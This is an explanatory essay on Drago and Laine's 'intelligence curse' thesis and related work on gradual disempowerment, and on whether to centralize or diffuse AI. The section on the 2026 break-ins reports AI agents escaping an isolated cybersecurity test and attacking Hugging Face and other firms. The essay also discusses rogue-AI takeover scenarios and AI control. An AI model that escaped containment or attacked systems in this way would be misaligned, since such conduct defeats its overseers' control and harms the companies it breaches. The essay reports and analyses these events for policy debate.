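# "Avert, Diffuse, Democratize": Drago and Laine's Response to the Intelligence Curse

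## The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse is a hypothesis about what happens to ordinary people once artificial intelligence can do their work. States and companies spend money on people today largely because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers. If AI brought in that money instead, this reason to spend would disappear. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (April 2025), describes how this could happen and proposes a three-part response: avert AI catastrophes, diffuse AI widely and democratize institutions. Drago and Laine argue that the curse sets in with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define in OpenAI's words as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Another group of researchers had proposed a closely related thesis, gradual disempowerment,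 three months earlier.

### How the essays came about

Drago studied history and politics at Oxford and managed local election campaigns in North Carolina. He then led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Laine came from AI safety research. Together they founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI models aligned to their users. It has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to Drago's biography at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS also lists Laine at Thinking Machines. Both have therefore had a commercial stake in user-aligned AI, one of the remedies they recommend.

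Laine's contribution came first. He published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) under his pen name on 28 December 2024. The essay disputes the common belief that money will stop mattering once AGI exists. Laine argued that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today, because talent is rare, people without it struggle to recognize it, and the most gifted often care more about their work than about pay. An AI with the same gifts would have none of these drawbacks, because anyone who could afford the computers could run another copy. Capital would then convert directly into results, while people without capital would lose the main thing they have to offer. Readers kept taking the essay to be about rich and poor, so Laine later added a note explaining that by capital he also meant factories and data centers, and that his chief worry was humanity's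 collective position and the chance of social change.

Readers still took the essay to be about inequality. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to it with an argument about investment returns. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, so someone a hundred times richer than a neighbor stays a hundred times richer however fast the economy grows.

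Drago's January 2025 post, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, aimed to name the phenomenon and build the evidence for it. He put the chance of AGI within one to twenty years above 90 percent, and expected the outcome to lock in one to five years after AI that beats people at most economic activity became widely available. He only sketched remedies, suggesting that voters might use the ballot box and inventors might build technology that keeps people economically relevant. Neither category included preventing AI catastrophes, which became the first part of the later program. On 9 April, *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) turned to what engineers should build. The full series followed the same month, with the earlier essays reworked as chapters.

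### The argument

Drago and Laine begin by explaining why powerful actors invest in people. These actors are states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape the world people live in. They argue that such actors invest out of self-interest, not kindness, because people yield a return, usually as taxes or profits, and can threaten an actor's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that builds schools, roads and fair courts gets a more productive population to tax. A technology company that does its engineers' laundry keeps engineers who might otherwise leave for a competitor.

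AI then removes the need for workers, starting at the bottom of large firms. In *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, Drago expected this to affect companies with more than 500 employees first, since their office work is the most exposed. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that completes junior employees' tasks 20 percent faster and 10 percent better, and costs $10,000 a year per job, at least 80 percent less than a person. Most firms would hire fewer beginners, then stop hiring them, rather than fire everyone immediately. A recession or a bad quarter would later prompt layoffs that would clear out the lowest layer and begin to reach management. As AI improved further, it would do almost every job, then every job below the top executives. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, some boards would dismiss the executives too.

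Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement, and they acknowledge that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow it. They expect it to affect programmers early and senior people in fields that depend on prestige or personal relationships later. The first stage has since become visible. Yale Insights' *The Real Job Destruction from AI is Hitting Before Careers Can Start* (2026) describes firms that slow hiring instead of laying people off, while unemployment rises much faster among young professionals than in the rest of the workforce. This is weaker evidence for the later stages, because the same firms are using AI to get more out of their existing staff, and slower hiring would look the same whether AI goes on to help those workers or replace them.

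How far wages would fall depends on how many tasks still require humans. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as automation spreads to every task. In another version, the share of tasks that only humans can do drops and then levels off, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Drago and Laine also quote Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, who guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages crash below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance that they do so before 2125.

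States would then need a source of revenue other than their people's earnings. According to the chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* that defines the term, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022 in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. The chapter treats it as a sign that the curse is taking hold when rich states' budgets come to look more like those two countries' budgets, with AI companies in place of oil.

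This would lead to a loss of investment in people. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money would gain from funding the schools. A state could tax AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, but it might fall behind rivals that left the money with the companies. Firms would also soon stop needing ordinary customers, since they could sell land, energy, computing power and robots to states and other firms pursuing their own aims.

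Drago and Laine base their argument on the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. Such states tend to have worse government and poorer citizens. This is known as the resource curse, though scholars dispute it. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries because the oil could run out. AI would not run out, would keep improving, and could staff the ministries and army.

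The curse takes full effect only if both of the original reasons to invest in people fail. The loss of revenue removes only the first, since people who earn nothing can still vote. In his January post, Drago granted that voting could overcome the curse in healthy democracies. He and Laine are more doubtful in the series. They think surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless, and they do not expect institutions to withstand opposing incentives indefinitely. They argue from history for giving incentives more weight than institutions.

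### Which societies can compete

In the social-contract chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that cultures and governments have great inertia, but they think material incentives shape societies more over the long run. They draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that social values change with the way a society gets its energy and food. Nearly all farming societies drifted toward hierarchy and patriarchy. Industrial states did better with educated workers, efficient markets and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs, and the world moved in that direction.

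The mechanism comes from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors. States must survive competition with other states, which limits the structures they can choose. Suppose every feasible society *s* has welfare *W(s)* and competitiveness *C(s)*, and only societies with *C(s)* above some threshold *c* survive. The best achievable welfare is then the highest *W(s)* among the survivors. A new technology enlarges the set of feasible societies, but if it also makes some harsh form of society very competitive, it raises *c*, and kinder societies may no longer survive. The best surviving society can then have lower welfare than the best one that survived before the technology.

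Drago and Laine use bronze and iron to illustrate how a technology can concentrate power or spread it. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a state could equip only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, who came to dominate the battlefield. Ironworking later let states arm much of the population. Massed infantry displaced the chariot elite, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine fear that AI will concentrate power as bronze did. Liberal democracy, education and prosperity make states strong at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

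Drago and Laine consider three ways in which AI might free states from this pressure. Abundance would ease it, but they see no natural limit to greed or rivalry, and they distrust any comfort that depends on the powerful continuing to favor the powerless. A single dominant actor would end the competition, but would leave no recourse if it turned out to be corrupt. They also think such dominance is unlikely, because they expect AI to advance gradually enough for several powers to keep up. They would welcome new methods of large-scale coordination, but expect AI to replace labor before those methods are ready.

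Drago and Laine draw hope from the same history, because if technology sets the terms of competition, people can change those terms by choosing what to build. This approach is called differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that safer or more useful ones arrive first. They take the idea from *My techno-optimism* by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who rejects both a general slowdown and a general rush. The idea underlies their whole program, which consists largely of things to build. It also assumes that a few deliberate choices can change a course that, by their own account, competition largely determines.

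### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, the month of Drago's post, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. The paper uses "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, including a society, gives people what they want. People keep societies aligned partly through explicit acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. More of the alignment is implicit, because economies, cultures and states cannot run without human work and thought and so cannot stray too far from human needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it end.

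People take part in the economy as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and pay for labor has absorbed around 60 percent for over a century. If AI takes over the work, people lose the income they use to steer production. In culture, an ideology that ruined its believers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not face that limit. The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues also use the rentier state as their example of a government that has grown independent of its citizens.

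*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy, culture and the state are at least as likely to worsen each other's problems as to correct them. The state can regulate markets and culture can restrain the state, but people with power in one system can also use it to influence the others for their own benefit. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI, the economy looks mended, but the state no longer depends on its citizens' work, and they now depend on its payments. The pressure to adopt AI also acts on all three systems at once, so no healthy system is left to correct the others.

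Disempowerment could be relative, with people comfortable but steadily less able to direct anything, or absolute, with people unable to afford land, energy and food in an economy that no longer produces for them. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes four kinds of remedy. The first is measurement, such as tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital. The second is limiting AI influence, for example through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue. The paper says these limits would probably be mostly stopgaps, because each one reduces profits, which encourages evasion, and countries that refuse them gain an advantage over countries that accept them. The third is strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes,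 better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The fourth is research into aligning whole societies of humans and machines, a field that barely exists. The paper concludes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

### How the two theses differ

Drago and Laine link to *Gradual Disempowerment* in their series, and the acknowledgements to *The Intelligence Curse* thank one of the paper's authors, David Duvenaud, for reviewing drafts. Laine nevertheless wrote that the two theses "are not equivalent", in a comment on the forum post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. In his view, the intelligence curse concerns what follows from economic, political and hard power, while gradual disempowerment also covers subtle ways in which culture can go wrong. He counts AI-enabled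 coups, which the researcher Tom Davidson has studied, as the most sudden form the intelligence curse could take.

The two accounts also differ on who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect humans to control the powerful actors, at least for a while, so the curse benefits the owners of AI companies and the rulers of states that tax them. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that everyone loses, as executives and ministers gradually hand decisions to systems they can no longer understand. The post Laine was commenting on takes the narrower view that power could well concentrate in a smaller group, but that these pressures would probably not disempower all humans. Laine replied that the disempowerment of all humans is plausible, and that the disempowerment of the vast majority is more plausible.

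A program that keeps people earning and voting would address most of what Drago and Laine fear, but it would do little about the cultural part of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even direct democracy could make a state more vulnerable if AI had already distorted its voters' culture.

### Two objections

One reader of Drago's January post doubted that AI would produce rentiers at all. The reader argued that oil in the ground keeps its value whatever its owner does, whereas an AI company must put everything it earns into the next model or fall behind for good, because competitors are always trying to build something stronger or cheaper. Drago answered a related objection, that AGI might act on its own drives and so not be a resource in any sense. He replied that his claim was about similar incentives and didn't require AGI to literally behave like a resource.

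The same answer applies here, since a company that spends its income on chips has no more need for workers than one that pays it out to shareholders. But the objection weakens the hope that AI profits could be shared the way Norway shares its oil money. Norway can do this because it has a surplus, and companies racing to reinvest would leave much less to tax. The reader who raised the objection thought the outcome would probably be even worse for the average person than rule by rentiers.

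Another critic, commenting on a forum post announcing *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that if people lose control for reasons other than misaligned AI, the cause is more likely to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than the slow loss of economic power, and that each of these may call for a different policy. Laine granted that selection pressure, the process by which less competitive states and firms give way to others, is often slow. But he said that it speeds up with the pace of change, and that its effects can build unnoticed and then arrive all at once in a crisis. He noted that the world wars forced through changes in the structure of states that industrialization had long been preparing. He also argued that leaders who see where things are heading can act before selection pressure forces them to. He added that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have no economic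 role, and conceded that the series mentions propaganda only in passing.

The critic answered that fast change, crises and better planning help plotters and propagandists at least as much. That reply is hard to rebut when deciding what to work on first, because a small group that controlled an AI-run army could seize power without waiting for mass unemployment, and no amount of useful employment would stop it. Laine's stronger point is about coups. A general strike can break a junta that needs workers, so people's economic role protects them against sudden dangers as well as slow ones.

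### The three-part response

In the solutions chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine explain that they reasoned backward from their goal of a free and prosperous society. Such a society needs institutions that answer to the people they serve, so Drago and Laine propose to democratize institutions. Institutions alone would not stay stable while the underlying incentives shifted, so they also propose to diffuse AI that makes people more productive and keeps them economically relevant for as long as possible. But powerful technology in many hands lets bad actors, human or AI, do great harm, and fear of that harm gives governments a reason to centralize AI and stop its spread. Drago and Laine therefore propose to avert catastrophes first, with defenses that do not concentrate power.

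## Avert: preventing AI catastrophes without centralizing power

Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes because of both the harm they would do and the political reaction they would cause. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that after an engineered pandemic or an attack by a rogue AI, governments could adopt controls that are politically impossible today, such as putting advanced AI under a single authority and stopping its spread. Once AI could replace most workers, that authority would control most of the economy's production, much as a central planner does. It would no longer need the people it governed, and the intelligence curse would set in.

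Drago and Laine cite the dictatorship of the proletariat, which Marxist-Leninist theory described as temporary. The state was supposed to wither away, but in practice Stalin gained a stronger state that had no reason to give up its powers. They also cite Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, which argues that governments gain powers in a crisis and tend to keep them, and Ole Wæver, who holds that merely calling something a security issue helps justify extraordinary measures. Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers, as they did when they eventually lifted their COVID-19 lockdowns.

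Drago and Laine call an AI-related disaster a "warning shot" if it falls short of an existential catastrophe but may signal worse to come. They rank five types, from least to most likely to change policy dramatically.

| Type of warning shot | Response they predict |
|---|---|
| Apparent malfunction: a small disruption, plausibly due to error | No policy change |
| Limited misuse: a person uses AI to cause a small disruption | Minimal change, mostly liability or criminal penalties |
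| Foreign catastrophe: a rival country's rogue AI, or a group from that country using AI, does large-scale harm | Dramatic measures to speed up AI at home |
| Large-scale misuse: a person uses AI for a terrorist attack or other major catastrophe | Dramatic centralization, if AI's role is clear |
| Large-scale autonomous attack: a rogue AI causes mass deaths, or people catch it trying | Dramatic centralization |

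### What followed the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the intruders reached five customer datasets. The incident was similar in scale to the apparent malfunctions at the top of the table, but nobody had ordered the attack, which is the distinguishing feature of the type at the bottom. Drago and Laine's list has no category for a small incident that was plainly autonomous.

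OpenAI reacted first. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

California sued OpenAI in November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses the company of providing little beyond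 public material in response to subpoenas, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

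Officials therefore did more than Drago and Laine predict in their table for a minor incident, though mostly by applying existing laws. Neither California nor the Commission tried to take control of AI, and both companies kept their models. These cases are a weak test of the main claim, which is about attacks that kill many people.

Another case comes closer to what Drago and Laine fear. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. A security concern was enough to prompt a request that fewer people work on the subject, even though no catastrophe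 had occurred. But this was only a request, and it covered one field of research. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced tighter access to the findings but no pause.

### Three proposals to centralize

Drago and Laine criticize three proposals that they think would bring on the curse. The first is from PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants an international agency to approve AI deployments, as well as training runs above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. Drago and Laine object that this is smaller than GPT-2, an early language model, and that the agency could overrule individual countries.

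They also quote PauseAI as conceding that centralization could make an AI takeover more likely by creating "a single point of failure". The quotation is misleading because, in PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, those words describe what would happen if one organization did all AI development, which the group says it does not propose. PauseAI's proposed agency would still be powerful, since the group wants its treaty enforced with sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention.

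The second proposal is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what could protect civilization if a discovery let ordinary people cause mass destruction. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. Drago and Laine call this Orwellian. Bostrom, however, was describing what protection against such a discovery might require. He largely left the drawbacks out of his analysis, though he acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from revolt.

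The third is a national project. In the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably by working with merged laboratories as it does with defense contractors. He says his main claim is descriptive, but he also defends the outcome. He argues that without a state project, a company's chief executive could become powerful enough to overthrow the government. In his view, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US military for centuries, while AI laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed.

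This is a serious reply, because keeping AI out of the state's hands does not by itself disperse power. But a point Aschenbrenner makes in a footnote weakens it. He remarks that an executive staging a coup would not need the laboratory's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. If AI systems also replaced a government's officers and officials, those people could no longer refuse illegal orders, which is one of the checks he relies on.

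The research group Forethought is less certain than either side. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the group finds it very unclear whether merging Western projects would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power.

### The case for a halt

Among supporters of a pause, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, has the best reply to Drago and Laine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,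 would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power.

This argument is strong by Drago and Laine's own reasoning. They object to authorities that would control all production "upon achieving and diffusing AGI". If an authority prevented AGI, it would not have that control, companies would still need workers, and states would still need taxpayers.

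The difficulty comes in lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition could be a globally monitored AI project, which might be the kind of monopoly Drago and Laine fear. In the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine also warned that perfect coordination between the American and Chinese governments might produce "a dual oligarchy".

A long halt would also need increasingly intrusive enforcement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Preventing this would mean policing research as well as chips, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed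 to be confident of success "extremely scary". He thinks a pause of a few years is more feasible than one of decades.

### Defense in layers

Drago and Laine propose making AI catastrophes so unlikely that nobody has a good reason to centralize power. They would use many imperfect defenses, arranged so that one catches what another misses. If three layers each stopped 90 percent of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness common to all three, so the real protection could be much weaker.

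Drago and Laine want sellers of dangerous biological materials to check who their customers are to help prevent pandemics. Companies that make DNA to order would screen their orders. In 2025, this screening was voluntary and covered mostly known pathogens. Wastewater monitoring would reveal any fast-spreading pathogen, and ultraviolet light in ventilation systems would disinfect air, much as the water treatment that ended cholera epidemics disinfected water. Faster vaccine approval would limit an outbreak that had already begun.

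In cybersecurity, Drago and Laine worry most about old software that runs physical infrastructure and belongs to organizations with little technical skill. AI could rewrite such programs to be more secure. It could also make formal verification, which proves mathematically that code behaves as intended, affordable on a large scale. Other AI tools would screen messages for fraud and manage who has access to what.

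Drago and Laine add two defenses against AI itself. The first is alignment research, which is meant to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The second is AI control, which is meant to keep systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are wrong. Drago and Laine want developers to rely on control until there is good evidence of alignment. They also want governments to fund the whole program through crash projects modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

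Events in 2026 support part of the plan for software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust, a language that prevents many common security errors, in 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Large rewrites have therefore become practical. But Bun's developers are skilled programmers, a group Drago and Laine already expected to upgrade quickly, and upgrading will be harder for water utilities and hospitals with old software.

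The discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, shows both the benefits and the risks of AI-assisted defense. Researchers found the flaws by auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

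The defenders prevailed in this case, but it exposed a danger that Scher and colleagues had already described. They argue that even if defenders can eventually secure all critical software, attackers may have capable AI before that work is finished. They also expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favor the attacker permanently. Drago and Laine's only solution for such technologies is to restrict access to them.

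### Where the line falls

Drago and Laine do accept restrictions. They want governments to require DNA suppliers to check their customers and to ban gain-of-function research, which creates pathogens capable of causing pandemics. In a footnote, they add that limiting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states would help prevent concentrated power. All of these measures require state power, and limiting a foreign state's AI would probably require some of the same chip controls as a pause in AI development.

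Drago and Laine give no general rule for which powers are acceptable. Their examples suggest that they would let a state forbid a dangerous activity but not take control of AI, and with it the economy. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction explicitly. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. A national regulator could likewise approve or stop AI training without owning a model.

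By this standard, Drago and Laine have a good case against a single national project and a much weaker one against domestic licensing. They go too far when they write that every lockdown or pause requires a "dramatic concentration of power". Their case is stronger internationally. Carlsmith points out that no neutral body exists there to do the regulator's job. Rival states would hesitate to show their most valuable AI secrets to inspectors who might pass them on, and a dominant country might end up enforcing the rules itself.

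### Whether extinction comes first

One commenter in the forum discussion thought the concern with jobs was misplaced. The commenter argued that AI able to automate the entire economy could do every task at companies that can already create military, chemical or biological threats, so it would be dangerous before everyone lost their jobs. They expected developers to reach superintelligence without understanding it, lose control of it and die along with everyone else.

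Laine agreed that such AI would be dangerous and noted that the series devotes a section to it. If misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, he wrote, there would be no mass unemployment. But humanity might survive and still face a coup, or states fighting each other with increasingly dangerous AI and little reason to spare their people. He thought it would be a poor showing if nobody had worked on those dangers.

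That is a good reason to work on both problems, but it leaves open what to do when the remedies conflict. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably accept a risky concentration of power to halt AI. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

Drago and Laine reply that the remedies conflict less than people suppose. A rogue AI trying to take over would meet more resistance if many others had capable AI, so spreading AI widely should slow the takeover. They make an exception for very fast self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. In that case, they say, the priority is to prevent any rogue AI from arising.

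A lead in AI matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose the most advanced AI is six months ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every year, it is about 1.4 times as capable as they are. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and its rivals may be able to do little to resist it, even together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly concludes that the faster AI improves, the more likely it is that the people in the first project to build AGI will decide what happens to the rest of the world.

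Even if AI progresses slowly, wide diffusion means that more developers could create a rogue AI and more criminals could misuse AI, especially if anyone can download the models. The other AIs must also resist a rogue AI, but at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the attack. Those agents all came from one company, so the episode is weak evidence of how independently built systems would behave. Still, developers who use similar training methods could produce similar failures. Diffusion protects people best when the AI they receive is trustworthy, so the second part of the program depends on progress on alignment.

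## Diffuse: keeping people economically useful and in control of AI

Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely for two reasons. People who can do more with AI have more to offer states and companies, which then have a reason to keep investing in them. Wide access also makes it harder for a few AI companies to capture most of the economy. Their precedent in *The Intelligence Curse* is the personal computer. They argue that computing would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power if ordinary people had never acquired computers of their own.

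Drago and Laine divide the plan into two stages. In the first, people and AI do complementary work, and the aim is to make this stage last as long as possible. In the second, AI does nearly everything better than people, who instead own AI systems, delegate to them and set their goals. Drago and Laine hope ownership will have spread widely by then. They also want to give politics time to adapt, because they expect a chaotic reaction if full automation arrives within one election cycle. They cite Russia's "shock therapy" of the 1990s, a sudden move to a market economy that let a few oligarchs seize the country's resources.

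### Tools that work with people

A technology complements labor if it raises the value of human work, and substitutes for labor if it does the work in a person's place. Drago and Laine want developers to favor complements, and they object to the industry's focus on agents that carry out whole tasks alone. Agency has several parts, including goals, awareness of the situation, planning and action, and no single system needs all of them. An AI could do the planning while a person sets the goal and handles exceptions. Chief executives already work this way, since someone else in the company is better than they are at each thing they do.

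Better interfaces, augmented reality and eventually noninvasive brain-computer interfaces would let people direct AI faster and more closely, though Drago and Laine concede that brain interfaces could also let governments read minds. If fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) were easy, a small business could build its own knowledge and taste into an AI. Individuals and small firms would keep control of their data and could sell access to it. Eventually they might run powerful models on their own chips. For now, AI is cheap largely because data centers pool many users' requests, so Drago and Laine suggest renting computing power with technical guarantees of privacy.

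Price also matters. A company would pay $20,000 a year for an AI that replaces a skilled employee, but the employee could hardly afford it. Drago and Laine count on open-weight models to push prices down, since anyone with the hardware can download and run them. They also want AI tutors for people changing jobs, and schools that rely less on short, easily graded exercises, because AI automates that kind of work first.

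### Local knowledge

The main reason to expect people to remain useful comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that central planning fails because an economy depends on knowledge that is local, unwritten and constantly changing, so no planner can collect it. Drago and Laine argue that, for the same reason, a person who has such knowledge, working with an AI that acts on it, could outperform a more powerful AI run from a distance.

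Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* develops the point with the example of a shopkeeper who rearranges goods and prices using know-how that outsiders cannot easily see. In chess and mathematics, the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, so Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance rapidly there without people.

Hayek's argument supports dispersed decisions, but it does not show that people must make them. An AI installed in the shop could watch the customers, remember every sale and set the prices itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that local data mattered much in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, his May 2025 critique of proposals like this one. A commenter there added that most people have little useful personal data that they could not include in their instructions to any model.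 Drago and Laine themselves suggest that people keep valuable data off the public internet and even obscure it, which would be unnecessary if AI could not absorb local knowledge.

### Wages and labor's share

People could stay useful and still matter less. A simple model, which is an illustration and does not appear in the essays, separates the two. Suppose the economy's output is

Y = [0.5·A^r + 0.5·L^r]^(1/r)

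where L is human labor, A is the amount of AI, and r measures how easily one replaces the other. Labor stays at 1 while AI grows from 1 to 9. The wage is what one more unit of labor adds to output, which is 0.5·Y^(1−r) when L is 1. Labor's share of output is then 1/(1 + A^r). Whatever the value of r, the wage starts at 0.5 and labor's share at 50 percent.

| After AI grows to 9 | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
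|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (r = −1) | 1.8 | 1.62 | 90% |
| Fairly easy substitution (r = 0.5) | 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |

With r = 0.5, the wage doubles while labor's share halves. Workers are better off, but most of the new output goes to whoever owns the AI. The curse depends mainly on labor's share, which measures how much powerful actors rely on people. A state that taxed all income equally would now get a quarter of its revenue from work instead of half. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by 44 percent, compared with 75 percent before AI grew. The wage matters too, since the state collects more tax from educating someone who earns twice as much, but it could do without that tax more easily than before.

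Labor's share of income has been falling in the United States. Measured in the national accounts as employees' pay and benefits, it peaked around 1970, decades before AI could replace many workers. Drago and Laine's theory predicts such a fall, but anything else that raised profits faster than pay would also cause one. The share alone is not enough to determine what caused the fall or whether wages fell.

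A national share also doesn't show differences among workers. Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is temporary and may widen inequality. They expect AI to help people most at the frontier of a field, where AI's own abilities are still patchy, and to raise the talent needed to compete there. They argue that even if only a small fraction of people remained useful, states and companies would still invest in people to cultivate exceptional talent. That would give them a reason to run schools, since gifted children could be found anywhere, but little reason to pay for everyone else's health care or retirement. Drago and Laine accept that redistribution would become more important.

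### Whether augmentation needs help

Greenblatt thought that Drago and Laine had chosen the wrong priorities. He argued that companies already have huge incentives to build products that make people more productive, so a few more people building them would change little. The products also might not prolong the period when people and AI work together by much, because they speed up AI development too, and much of the economy would probably be slow to adopt them.

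In April 2025, Drago and Laine called the coding tool Cursor the fastest-growing AI startup and praised it for putting the human "firmly in the driver's seat". Greenblatt did not consider it a positive development. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026). Cursor's growth showed that programmers wanted such a tool. Its sale is a setback for decentralization, because Drago and Laine hoped independent firms like Cursor would spread ownership, and it now belongs to a large AI developer.

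In reply to Greenblatt, Laine argued that the value of augmentation depends partly on how fast AI advances. Rapid progress leaves less time for public debate, but it also lets people achieve more with AI in their last years of useful work, so they could enter the period of full automation with more power. He also stressed path dependence, or how much accidents and early choices determine what people build. For example, he wrote that computer interfaces would be meaningfully worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. He thought culture and circumstance accounted for closer to 50 percent than 5 percent of the race toward autonomous AI.

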